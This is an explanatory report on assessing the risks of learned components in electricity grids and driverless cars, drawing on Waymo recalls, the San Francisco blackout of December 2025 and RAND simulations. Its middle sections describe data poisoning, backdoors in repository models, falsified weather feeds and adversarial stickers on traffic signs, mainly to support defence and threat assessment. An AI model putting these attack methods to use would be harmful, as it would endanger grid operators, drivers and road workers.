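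Roadworks belong on any list of driving situations, so a conventional analysis could also have included them, but it would have been much less likely to find the conflict between two hazards. Changing lanes to avoid a slow lorry is normally right, but it becomes dangerous when the next lane is full of workers. Analysts using FMEA examine failures one at a time and would probably not consider the two hazards together. Those using STPA look for conditions in which a correct command becomes unsafe, which leads fairly directly to this case.

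Waymo's new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car whenever it might be in one. Every driverless car had it by 29 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, and the company soon stopped freeway trips nationwide. Its new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. As of 30 November the only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. Waymo said the closed-lane incidents caused no reported collisions or injuries (*Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, The Straits Times).

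In one autumn incident that involved no roadworks, police cars were driving slowly across a freeway in San Francisco to hold back traffic, and a Waymo car tried to pass them, briefly using the shoulder. The freeway was closed, but no cones or signs marked it. A team that had recorded the spring hazard as "construction zone" could have fixed and tested everything under that heading without considering such a closure. "A lane closed to traffic, however it is marked" would have been a better entry. But at least some of the other autumn incidents happened in ordinary construction zones, so a narrow description cannot explain all of them.

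The second November recall concerns officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. The failure resembles that of the braking planner that treats a lost detection as a clear path. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the school-bus recall, in which cars also moved off too early. The filings do not connect the two recalls, but an analyst who had found one such hazard would have good reason to search for others of the same kind.

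### The forecaster's unusual days

The same search works for the net-load forecaster. Its hard cases are mostly holidays, major events and extreme weather, each of which has too few examples in the training data.

| Condition | Why the forecast may be wrong | Notice | Possible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public holiday | Few past examples, on different days of the week | Years | Use similar past days, and have staff review the forecast |
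| Televised final | Millions of people switch on kettles and lights at the same moment | Weeks | Hold fast-starting plants ready for the breaks |
| Solar eclipse | Solar output falls and recovers within a few hours | Years | Calculate the loss of sunlight directly |
| Extreme cold | Demand may rise faster per degree than in ordinary cold | Days | Add reserve below a set temperature |

Five years of data contain only five Christmas Days, and from 2021 to 2025 none fell on a Friday, as Christmas does in 2026. Combinations of conditions are rarer still. Winter Storm Elliott reached PJM's area on 23 December 2022, the Friday before Christmas, and demand ran well above the forecast. A model could have learned the effects of cold weather and of the holiday season from data that never included the two together.

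A requirement that covers the whole year can hide these failures, much as the 95% of images could hide a sign the detector never saw. The requirement for the forecast, for example, allows it to be more than 3 GW too low on at most 1 evening in 200. A forecaster that falls that far short once a year, always on one of the five coldest evenings, passes with 1 failure in 365 but fails on 1 of those five. The operator therefore needs a separate limit for each hard condition, just as Hawkins requires his detector to keep its score in rain and fog.

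Neighbouring hours resemble each other, so if a developer picks test hours at random, the model may train on 17:00 of a storm and be tested on 18:00 of the same storm. The developer should instead hold back whole storms and whole holidays for testing. With five Christmases, that could mean training on four and testing on one, but one is too few to establish an error rate. The developer can create more examples by rerunning an old cold snap with today's solar capacity and heat pumps. But the adjusted demand comes from another model, so these artificial days have the same weakness as artificial rain. ERCOT's additional neural network for extreme weather also has to learn from few examples.

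No power-sector standard appears to do what ISO 21448 does for road vehicles. The N-1 rule's contingency list covers only losses of equipment. NERC's standard TPL-008-1 requires planners to study whether the transmission network would cope with extreme heat and cold, but not whether a forecasting model would. EPRI's framework is still an outline. ISO also points to ISO/IEC TR 5469, which gives guidance for any industry on AI in safety functions, though a forecasting model that only advises staff may not count as a safety function. In the meantime, a utility can use ISO 21448's four areas, since they aren't specific to roads.

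Since the operator learns the actual net load the next day, staff can review every evening with an error above 2 GW and identify the condition that caused it. For example, the pandemic restrictions of 2020 were an unknown condition in February but had become obvious by April.

### Whether the list can ever be complete

Critics of this approach correctly object that no one can show the list of conditions is complete, a problem shared by every method that begins with a list. Vehicles can drive a million kilometres without meeting an unlisted condition and still meet one in the next thousand. A developer who has overlooked a condition will probably leave it out of the simulations too.

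Defenders reply that completeness was never the aim. ISO describes the goal as a convincing claim that there is no unreasonable risk, and expects manufacturers to keep re-evaluating that claim after the car goes on sale. What matters for risk is how often the car will meet a condition missing from the list, and a developer can estimate that without knowing what the condition is. A rule that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, gives a rough figure:

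share of future encounters with a new condition ≈ conditions seen exactly once / all encounters so far

If test cars log 400 hazardous encounters, and 12 conditions appear only once among them, about 3% of future hazardous encounters will involve a condition that isn't in the log. This estimate holds only while the cars drive in the same places and weather. It also ignores severity, so a new condition that leads to a scratched bumper counts as much as one that leads to a road worker's death.

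Some safeguards work without a list of the conditions a component cannot handle. A minimum power reserve can cover a forecast error whatever its cause, and a car that slows when it might be in a construction zone gains time even if its interpretation of the scene is wrong. But a 3 GW reserve does not cover a 4 GW error, and the car slows only if it detects signs of trouble.

The Waymo recalls support the critics less than they appear to, because anyone would list floods, roadworks and police officers as conditions to check. The problem was how broadly the company had defined these conditions, how it weighed them against each other, or how well it had tested the fixes. The recalls are also a problem for the defenders, because learning from cars in service depends on the first few failures being harmless, and California's regulator noted that there were workers in the construction zones.

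An assessor can check whether a list of conditions is badly incomplete by having two groups, such as the developers and a road maintenance crew, each write down the conditions they would worry about, without conferring. Suppose the developers list 40, the crew lists 30, and 24 appear on both. If the lists are independent, the total is about 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. The groups have named 46 between them, so about four are missing. The true total is probably higher, because people tend to overlook the same things. The developers can immediately begin testing the 6 conditions that only the crew named.

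## Finding ways an attacker could exploit a learned component

Good's estimate of unlisted conditions works only if those conditions arise by chance. An attacker can look for a condition that a learned component handles badly and create it on purpose. For example, an attacker could time a misleading weather forecast, of a kind that would arise naturally once in twenty years, for the coldest evening of this winter.

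Security teams usually start by listing devices and who may log in to each one, which works well against an intruder who breaks into a control-room server. But an attack on the net-load forecaster or the object detector can succeed without a break-in to any of those devices. The forecaster also depends on a vendor's weather data, past demand records that engineers copied elsewhere for training, the trained model file, and the channel through which the supplier sends updates. Several of these are outside the utility's network. The detector depends on whatever is in front of its camera, where anyone can place a printed image.

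### Poisoned data, false inputs and compromised suppliers

Stewart and colleagues take their definitions of attacks on AI from OWASP, an organisation that publishes lists of common software vulnerabilities. In data poisoning, an attacker alters the training data so that the model learns the wrong behaviour. If someone lowered the recorded demand for past cold evenings, the forecaster would learn to underestimate demand on such evenings, and the grid would have too little reserve on the next one. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) simulates both raising the figures, which leads to overestimates that waste money, and lowering them in an attempt to cause a blackout.

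An attacker could poison the training images so that the detector ignores road workers who wear one particular jacket, and the car would not brake for them. The developer's tests would not reveal this flaw if the test images contained no such jackets.

Input manipulation changes the data a model receives in use, without changing the model itself. Suppose false weather data make the forecaster expect 8 GW of solar output instead of the 5 GW that accurate data would give. The net-load forecast falls from 70 to 67 GW, so the planned generation and the 3 GW of reserve together cover only 70 GW. If net load reaches 70 GW, meeting it uses all the reserve, and the loss of a 1.6 GW power station would leave the grid short. An attacker could also place a printed picture of a pedestrian beside a fast road. If the detector mistook it for a real person, the car could brake hard and the car behind might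 hit it.

The attacker could mislead the forecaster without entering the utility's network. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) argues this for forecasts that use public weather data, and adds that a wrong forecast could also spoil the plan for restoring supply after an outage. The weather forecast may itself come from a learned model. In *Forecasting Fails* (2025), researchers changed the starting data of an AI weather model in software and steered its forecast towards a chosen result. In a test with no constraint on the changes, they produced a false global temperature event.

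A supply-chain compromise happens before the component reaches its user. *SoK* (Thapa, Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) defines the AI supply chain as everything needed to build and run a system, including data sources, labelling, model files, software libraries, cloud providers and update channels. It warns that one compromise can affect otherwise unrelated organisations. If several grid operators bought the same altered forecasting model, they could all run short of power in the same hour, when each was counting on buying it from the others. A tampered update to the detector could stop a whole fleet of cars from braking for pedestrians.

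T&D World's *7 AI Threats Utilities and Co-ops Are Not Ready For* notes that models from public repositories may contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that only certain inputs trigger. Testing may not catch a backdoor, because a tester who does not know those inputs is unlikely to try them.

### A threat assessment step by step

The assessor begins by listing the assets, which are the things whose alteration, loss or disclosure could cause harm. For the forecaster, these are the training data, the model file, the live inputs, the forecasts and the supplier's update channel. The list should also name who holds each asset. The assessor has found a gap if no one at the utility knows where the supplier keeps its copy of the training data.

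To identify threats, NERC's 2024 white paper on machine learning uses two public tools, STRIDE and MITRE ATLAS. Microsoft engineers devised STRIDE in the late 1990s as a checklist of six kinds of threat, whose initials form its name. The assessor goes through it for each asset:

| Threat | Net-load forecaster | Object detector |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing (using a false identity) | An impostor sends weather data in the vendor's name | An impostor sends an update in the supplier's name |
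| Tampering | Someone alters past demand in the training data | Someone changes the labels on training images |
| Repudiation (denying an action that no record proves) | No log shows who changed the training data | No log shows who approved an update |
| Information disclosure | Outsiders learn how the forecaster responds to each input | Someone copies the model file from a car |
| Denial of service | The weather feed stops just before the day-ahead market closes | A bright light blinds the camera |
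| Elevation of privilege (gaining more access than intended) | The weather vendor's account can also replace the model | The entertainment system can write to the braking computer |

A roadside picture of a pedestrian does not fit neatly into the STRIDE checklist, because no one has altered the car or logged in under a false name. ATLAS helps with such cases. It catalogues attacks on AI systems, drawing on real incidents and research demonstrations, and is maintained by the non-profit research organisation MITRE. The assessor can compare the STRIDE results with ATLAS and add anything missing. Neither tool shows how likely an attack is.

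The assessor estimates an attack's feasibility from what the attacker would need, such as access, knowledge, time and equipment. If each home uses 1.5 kW in the evening, an attacker would have to make about 670,000 household meters read zero to hide 1 GW of demand. A single false weather feed for the region could shift the demand forecast by as much, so the feed deserves more protection than any one meter.

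To estimate impact, the assessor can start with the worst credible outcome from triage, but has to reconsider any safeguard that an attacker could defeat at the same time. For example, a second weather vendor offers little protection if both vendors build their forecasts from the same public data. The attacker can also time the attack for an evening when the grid is already under strain.

Finally, the organisation decides how to treat the risk. It can remove the exposed feature, reduce the risk, share it through a contract or insurance, or accept it. Sometimes a simple check reduces the risk. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) describes attacks that manipulate the inputs of a model that forecasts electricity prices. The largest changes were to the day-ahead solar and onshore wind forecasts, and some of the altered solar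 values were negative, which is impossible. Replacing negative values with zero removed much of one attack's effect in some cases. An attacker who kept every value plausible would pass this check, so the operator should also compare the feed with another source.

Range checks will not catch false but plausible values, so training data need different treatment. In March 2023, EPRI recommended supply-chain controls and data lineage, a record of where data came from and how they have changed. An engineer who finds false figures can use this record to find which models were trained on them and retrain those models on an earlier copy of the data.

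### Manipulated demand data in software tests

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Repair and Audit*, measured how far manipulated demand readings shift a forecast. They used software and recorded data, with no live grid, and tested two general-purpose forecasting models, TimesFM and TimeLLM. For each model, they compared the forecast from manipulated readings with the forecast from clean ones:

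relative squared error = sum of squared differences / sum of squared deviations of the clean forecast from its own average

A score of 0 means the manipulation had no effect. A score of 1 means the manipulated forecast is as far from the clean one as a flat line at the clean forecast's average would be. On two of the three datasets, TimesFM scored between 0.52 and 1.28, and TimeLLM between 0.83 and 10.4. Some scores on the third dataset were in the hundreds of thousands, probably because the formula divided by a number close to zero, so those scores are best ignored.

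These shifts are large, but so were the attacker's changes to the readings. By the same measure, the manipulated readings on those two datasets scored between 2.4 and 11.5, so they were further from the true readings than a flat line would be. An operator who compared them with the previous day's readings might well notice the change.

The assumed attacker, who controls some of the meters and cannot see inside the model but can query the working forecaster to learn how it responds, is only partly realistic. Anyone with an account may be able to query a commercial cloud service, but outsiders should not be able to query a forecaster inside a control room. An attacker would also need to control a very large number of meters to affect a whole region's forecast. The results are therefore more relevant to a small utility that uses a cloud service than to an operator such as MISO.

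Shi and colleagues also tested defences, scoring detection from 0 to 1 with a measure that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. A commercial anomaly detector never scored above 0.32, while their own best detector scored above 0.91 in every test. Their detector learned from labelled examples of manipulated data and was tested against two attack methods, so it could do worse against an unfamiliar one.

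The software also tries to repair suspicious readings by using similar past readings. The repair made the forecast noticeably worse in 2.1% of cases under ordinary conditions and in 9.7% for rare events. The software attempted a repair in only 55% of rare-event cases because it often had no good match. The defence is therefore weakest on unusual days, when forecasting is also harder.

### Altered traffic signs on real roads

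The best evidence for vehicles comes from physical tests. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) put stickers on stop signs and 25 mph signs to try to hide them from four production car models. They tested 30 combinations of sign, car and published attack method. Two worked every time and the other 28 never did, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average of 51.6%.

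This attacker is realistic, since Wang and colleagues designed the stickers using publicly available models, without access to the cars' software. An attacker who knows the model can do much better. In *The Outline of Deception* (2025), an attacker with full knowledge of an academic model fooled it with printed signs in close to 80% of physical tests, though the signs worked less often from farther away. Keeping the model file secret is therefore worthwhile, but it cannot be the only defence.

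Wang and colleagues think the cars resisted partly because they remember signs. Once a car has recognised a sign, it keeps the result until it has passed the sign. To hide a sign, the stickers have to work at every moment when the car could recognise it, whereas a false sign has to work only once. If an attack succeeds with probability p at each of n independent moments, then:

chance of hiding a sign = pⁿ

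chance of a false sign being accepted = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a pass consists of 20 independent moments, stickers that work 90% of the time at each moment hide the sign at every moment in only 12% of passes, while a false sign that works 10% of the time at each moment succeeds at least once in 88% of passes. The real difference is probably smaller because successive moments share the same light and viewing angle.

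In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), researchers drove commercial vehicles past false speed-limit and "Children Crossing" signs, ten times per scenario. The cars displayed the false sign on the dashboard in 97% of passes. The researchers counted this as a success, so the figure does not show how often a car would have changed speed.

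The braking planner has the same trade-off. Requiring it to keep braking after the detector loses a pedestrian makes it harder for an attacker to hide someone from a car that is already braking, but also makes a brief false detection more disruptive.

### ISO/SAE 21434 and the CIP standards

ISO/SAE 21434 is the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover the North American grid. The vehicle standard starts from possible harm, while the CIP standards start from the systems a utility owns:

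| | ISO/SAE 21434 | NERC CIP standards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Harm that an attack on the vehicle could cause | Computer systems that the grid depends on |
| Ranking | Each threat, by impact and feasibility | Each system, as high, medium or low impact |
| Suppliers | A written division of security work with each supplier | Vendor risk assessments under CIP-013 |
| Training data | An asset, if the engineers list them | Covered when stored on a protected device |
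| False inputs from outside | A threat, if the engineers think of them | Mostly outside the standards |

Engineers using ISO/SAE 21434 rate an attack's impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy. One accepted way to rate its feasibility is by the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attacker would need. The roadside picture of a pedestrian would rate as highly feasible because it takes little of any of these, and the resulting crash could be serious. But the standard doesn't list attacks on learned components, so a team that has never heard of data poisoning could complete the analysis without considering it.

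The CIP standards give a utility a specific list of systems and controls, which makes compliance easier to check. They define which devices to protect partly by whether a device's loss or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. A forecasting model that helps set the next day's reserve could fall outside that definition, even though its errors could leave the grid with too little reserve. CIP-010 governs changes to protected systems but not changes in a vendor's weather data. Stewart and colleagues conclude that the CIP standards do not fully address risks specific to AI.

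The supply-chain rules come closest to closing this gap. According to T&D World, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates the US transmission grid, used its 2025 audit findings to tell utilities to evaluate the compliance risks of cloud services and outside AI suppliers. T&D World also reports that CIP-003-9 extended baseline security requirements to low-impact facilities. A utility can go further by starting from a harmful outcome, as the vehicle industry does. If it starts from an evening with too little reserve and lists everything an attacker could alter to cause that, the list will include the weather feed, regardless of who owns it.

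### Ordinary intrusion or attacks on the model

Some security researchers think utilities should worry more about ordinary intrusion, because it is much more common than attacks on learned components. Shi and colleagues cite the Industroyer malware, which caused a blackout in Ukraine in 2016 by sending commands to grid equipment. They also cite a warning from US agencies that state-backed attackers are exploiting industrial controllers at energy and water facilities. An attacker who can open a circuit breaker directly has little reason to spend months misleading a forecast. The failure of 28 of the 30 sticker attacks also suggests that many laboratory attacks would achieve little outside it.

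Thapa and colleagues give more weight to the future. They argue that more capable AI is making attacks easier, increasing the number of people who can attempt one and giving defenders less time to respond. But their examples include reconnaissance, deceiving staff and adapting known software exploits, all of which also help with ordinary intrusion. Easier attacks are therefore a reason to spend more on security in general, but they do not by themselves justify moving money from protecting the network to protecting the forecaster.

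A better reason to protect learned components is that an attack on one may go unnoticed. Malware that causes a blackout leaves evidence on the equipment, but a forecast that is 3 GW too low because of false weather data looks like any other bad forecast. The lack of recorded cases is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare. If the operator keeps the weather data used for each forecast, staff can check that data against an independent source after every large error.

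Most utilities should put ordinary security first, because strong passwords and separated networks also protect the training data and the model file. They should then prioritize measures that help even if no one attacks, such as a minimum reserve and a comparison between two weather feeds. The comparison can reveal a broken sensor as well as a falsified reading.

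## Assessing many learned controllers at once, and the links between power and traffic

A fleet of cars can fail together without an attacker, because every car runs the same software. Suppose each of 1,000 driverless taxis is stuck for one minute in every 1,000. If the cars get stuck independently, about one is stuck at any moment, and other drivers go round it. If they all get stuck for the same reason, such as unlit traffic lights, the streets are clear for 999 minutes and then all 1,000 cars block them at once. Each car has the same record in both cases, so an assessor who approves cars one at a time cannot tell the two fleets apart. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale when two detection channels share a blind spot.

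Shared software also makes repairs faster. Waymo's interim flood restrictions reached every recalled car on the day of the incident, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*.

Controllers from different makers can also act together if they respond to the same signal. One home battery that charges when power is cheap has no effect on the price, so its maker can test it against last year's prices. Half a million such batteries would change the price, and none of the makers' tests would show the effect.

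### RAND's simulation of a grid with many AI users

At the research organisation RAND, Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, simulated a grid on which a growing number of companies use AI. The model has two kinds of operator. Generators choose how much power to produce and try to keep their costs down. Load aggregators, which manage demand for groups of customers, choose how much power to take and earn money from it. Both kinds pay a heavy penalty if production and consumption don't match. In outline, the score for the whole grid is:

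grid score = aggregators' benefits − generators' costs − penalty for any mismatch

At each step, the program picks one operator at random to revise its choice, unless a simulated network fault has cut that operator off. The operator usually picks the option with the highest payoff, but occasionally picks a poor one. Operators with AI can choose any option, while those without it can choose only options close to their current one. The researchers gave AI to 1, 3, 6, 10 or 12 operators of each kind, and also tried giving it to six operators of only one kind. They ran each set-up 50 times, with 1,000 steps per run.

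With one AI user of each kind, the average final score was about −1.5 × 10⁴, where the best possible score is close to zero. As the number of AI users grew, more runs failed, with scores around −4.5 × 10⁶, about 300 times as far from zero. The paper does not give the number of failed runs or the average decline across all runs. It is also inconsistent about how many AI users cause instability, describing six of each kind as stable in one passage and unstable in another.

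Tapia and colleagues attribute the decline to the size of the mistakes. An operator with AI can jump from one end of its range to the other, so its rare mistakes can be very large. The next operator to act may be the wrong kind to correct the mistake, may be unable to change its output enough, or may make its own mistake. Operators without AI move in small steps, so their mistakes are easy to correct, and they steady the grid.

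To check this, the researchers restricted the AI users to nearby options as well. The runs then settled at about −9.7 × 10⁵, which is much better than the collapse but still 65 times as far from zero as the result with one unrestricted AI user of each kind. Three other advantages of AI (faster decisions, fewer network faults and a better chance of picking the best option) did not cause a collapse when the researchers tested them separately.

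This is weak evidence about real grids. The researchers built on a 2020 model by Shengyi Wang and colleagues but could not fully reproduce its results. Their version has a best score near zero that the original lacked, and they acknowledge that the gap between the two outcomes may come from their own settings. The model has no power lines that can overload, so it cannot simulate a spreading blackout, and its score can't be converted into a number of homes without power. RAND released the work as a working paper, without formal peer review.

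The label "AI" also needs care, because the simulation tests the effect of how widely operators may choose. In the original model, every operator can choose from every option, and many runs of RAND's version of that model also collapsed. A company whose human staff made large, sudden changes would have the same effect as one using AI. RAND's summary for general readers says operators without AI struggled to make sense of the others' moves, but each operator in the model just picks from a list, and nothing in the model represents understanding.

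### When 100,000 cars start charging together

Charging software for electric cars can cause a large, sudden rise in electricity demand even if its decisions are very simple. For example, a learned scheduler might predict overnight prices and start charging each car at the cheapest minute. If 100,000 cars use the same forecast, they could all start at 02:00. At 7 kW each, they would raise demand by 700 MW.

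The European Commission's regulation requires operators in continental Europe to size their fastest reserve for a sudden imbalance of 3,000 MW in either direction. The charging step is 23% of that, so the reserve could cover it. About 430,000 cars would use up the full 3,000 MW. But the reserve is mainly for the loss of large power stations, and if 2,500 MW of generation failed in the same minute, the total imbalance would be 3,200 MW.

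A random delay makes the step much smaller. If each car waits for a random time of up to an hour, the average rise is:

700 MW / 60 minutes ≈ 11.7 MW per minute

Since 2022, Great Britain has required new home chargers to have a random delay of up to ten minutes by default. That would spread the 700 MW over ten minutes, at about 70 MW a minute. With this many cars, the amount in a given minute would rarely differ from that by more than 1 MW by chance.

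Even with the delay, demand still ends up 700 MW higher if the cars charge for several hours, and 60 cars on one street could still overload a transformer rated at 400 kW. Local networks need a cap on how many cars charge at once. Engineers also have to randomise when charging ends, because if the price rises at 06:00 and every car stops then, the grid suddenly has too much power.

A learned scheduler can make charging harder to forecast than a simple timer does. A timer starts charging the cars at the same time every night, so the net-load forecaster can learn the pattern. If an update to the charging software moves the cars from midnight to 02:00, the forecaster's training data are out of date by the next morning, and its developers may not learn of the change until they see a large error. So many cars charging at once may also push up the 02:00 price, so that a retrained scheduler picks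 03:00 instead. The random delay should therefore be in ordinary code that runs after the model has chosen a time, where retraining cannot remove it.

The same kind of control helps the grid when used well. In other work that RAND describes, researchers modelled a very cold week in Europe and found that software that moved demand to cheaper hours improved energy reserves and prevented sharp swings, though it had little effect on prices.

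### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers there (Fortune, 2025). The outage also knocked out traffic signals and mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

The best accounts of what followed are two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission. One is from Waymo (2026), and the other is SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also gives the views of the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

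| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cope without notable trouble |
| 14:18 | Dispatchers send firefighters to the substation, where they have to move a Waymo car to let more units through |
| 15:00 | Waymo starts to recall some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 17:00 | The cars' requests for human help far exceed the usual number |
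| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, meets a stopped Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives most of its reports about stopped cars |

Between noon and 23:00, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that staff or emergency crews had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. It also reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure appears to count stops rather than cars.

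*Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) gives Waymo's account of the cause. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests came in faster than staff could answer, and cars waited at junctions for a reply. Waymo says it introduced these checks early on as a precaution and that they worked in smaller outages.

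A simple calculation shows why a larger fleet can fail where a smaller one copes. Suppose each car asks for help every 16 minutes on average during a blackout, and 20 remote staff each answer two requests a minute. A fleet of 400 cars makes 25 requests a minute and the staff can answer 40, so no lasting queue forms. A fleet of 800 makes 50, and the queue grows. Cars that are waiting make no new requests, so it levels off when:

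(800 − waiting cars) / 16 = 40

That gives 160 cars stopped in the street, each waiting about four minutes, although the cars themselves have not changed. Waymo's real numbers are not public, because the company declined at a city hearing in March 2026 to give its ratio of remote staff to cars. Its account also does not rule out that the loss of mobile networks made the delays worse.

The harm caused by the driverless cars is hard to separate from that caused by the power cut. Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the number of dark signals, and SFMTA agrees that the city's records cannot be used to attribute it precisely. Still, the city counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers also called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold.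 Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's co-chief executive to ask the company to take its cars off the streets, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. At the hearing, Waymo reported more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. These changes address the queue, but only another large blackout or a realistic exercise would show whether they are enough.

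### Which assessment could have found the hazard

A grid assessment would probably have missed it. An analyst applying the N-1 rule could include the loss of a substation, but would not consider how a taxi fleet reacts to that loss. A utility's triage of its own AI tools would not have helped either, because the cars belong to another company.

The vehicle assessment came closer. Waymo knew about dark signals and had given its cars a rule for them. But a test of one car at one dark junction, with a member of staff ready to answer, would have passed. STPA could have found the problem if the analyst had drawn the control structure around the whole fleet. The remote staff then appear as a controller, and their confirmation is a control action that can come too late when hundreds of cars ask at once. One resulting requirement could be:

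*If cars wait more than 30 seconds on average for confirmation, the fleet's software must stop accepting passengers and direct cars that can still move to park out of traffic.*

The analysts would still have needed information from outside the company. PG&E knows how large an area one fault can black out, and the city knows which streets its ambulances depend on.

The case also complicates the common recommendation of human oversight. Sharma and Pursiainen describe electricity and communications as hubs through which an AI failure can spread to other sectors. They want human approval before high-consequence actions, and Tapia and colleagues also recommend human oversight. In San Francisco, the trouble spread from the power supply to the AI, and human approval was the bottleneck. An assessor who relies on human approval should therefore find out how many requests a minute the staff can handle,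 and what the system does when requests exceed that rate.

### Joint simulation, stress tests and limits

A joint simulation runs a grid model and a traffic model side by side. The grid model simulates the loss of a substation and calculates which signals, chargers and mobile masts lose power. The traffic model simulates the cars' movements under those conditions and counts their requests for help and how many are charging at each depot. The grid model uses those charging numbers to update electricity demand, and the cycle repeats. Such a simulation could predict a queue for remote help or a surge in demand after power returns. For example, 800 cars recharging at 50 kW each would add 40 MW at a few depots.

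The result depends on how well the simulated cars match real ones. If the traffic model assumes that every car crosses a junction without asking for help when the traffic lights are out, it will show no queue. The fleet operator owns the real driving software and may not want to share it, and there have been few large blackouts to check the model against.

A cheaper option is a stress test across sectors, in which staff from the utility, the fleet operators, the mobile networks and the city work through an emergency scenario together, such as a blackout at dusk that cuts power to the depots and disrupts phone service. SFMTA wants the state to require emergency plans that match the size of each fleet, exercises to test them, and updates as fleets grow. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the engineer Philip Koopman argues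 that after a failed response to a blackout, regulators should demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. Discussing a scenario can expose a hotline with too few staff, but it cannot measure a queue, and it covers only the events that the organisers choose.

Assessing only power cuts would be too narrow. Over the Fourth of July in 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, 2026). The mayor then asked the state for standards covering major events as well as emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic*, 2026).

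Limits on simultaneous action can help even when no one has foreseen the event:

| What the units share | What they could do at once | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| A price forecast | Start or stop charging | A random delay, and a cap on each local network |
| A software version | Make the same new mistake | A trial of each update on a few cars first |
| Remote staff | Wait for an answer in traffic | A maximum number of cars for each member of staff |
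| Power at the depots | Run out of charge | Enough charge held back to reach a parking place |

Each limit has a drawback. If Waymo had tried its flood restrictions on a few cars first, the others could have kept driving into water in the meantime. In RAND's simulation, restricting the AI users prevented the collapse but ruled out the best scores. The strictest limit is to take the whole fleet off the road. After several cars stalled in heavy rain in November 2026, Waymo paused its Bay Area service before the next storms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). A pause keeps stalled cars off the streets, but passengers have to find another way to travel in bad weather.

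### A risk that no single body owns

The main difficulty with all these methods is that no single body is responsible for the combined risk. PG&E is responsible for the substation, the city for its signals and ambulances, and Waymo for its cars. California's Department of Motor Vehicles permits the cars to drive. The Public Utilities Commission comes closest to covering both sectors because it regulates both PG&E and robotaxi passenger services, but it does not run the signals or emergency services. Stewart and colleagues see a similar problem within the power sector, where AI creates risks shared by utilities, vendors, regulators and developers.

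Companies have weak incentives to assess the links between power and traffic. A utility gains little by studying robotaxis, and a fleet operator does not bear all the harm when an ambulance is late. Waymo told the commission in its filing that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's new rules to address, while the city asked the commission to make disaster planning an early priority. Waymo voluntarily released its total number of stops but treats its detailed records as confidential, so the city cannot see where the cars stopped or for how long. Without those details, city planners cannot tell which ambulance routes are most at risk.

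Some partial arrangements have begun. San Francisco's transportation authority plans to use a federal grant to develop joint emergency protocols with a neighbouring county. RAND proposes that regulators require power companies to report any use of AI in the electricity system, which would at least let someone count how many controllers share a model or a signal. Companies can exchange the most important figures without a new rule. A charging company can tell the grid operator how many megawatts its software could switch on in one minute, and a utility can tell fleet operators how large an area a single fault could leave without power.

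## Gathering enough evidence before deployment

Before a learned component goes into service, someone has to decide whether it has passed enough tests. The most obvious evidence is a run of trials without a failure, but for rare and serious harms the run has to be extremely long.

### What a run without failures can show

Suppose a component has the same chance p of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent. Then:

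chance of no failure in n trials = (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of seeing no failures in n trials falls to 5% when the failure rate p is about 3/n. At any higher rate, at least 95% of such runs would contain a failure, so statisticians use 3/n as the 95% upper bound on the rate. For example, after 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the component's failure rate is still 1 in 100.

In 2016, researchers at RAND applied this reasoning to driverless cars. The US traffic death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet would have had to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have needed about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

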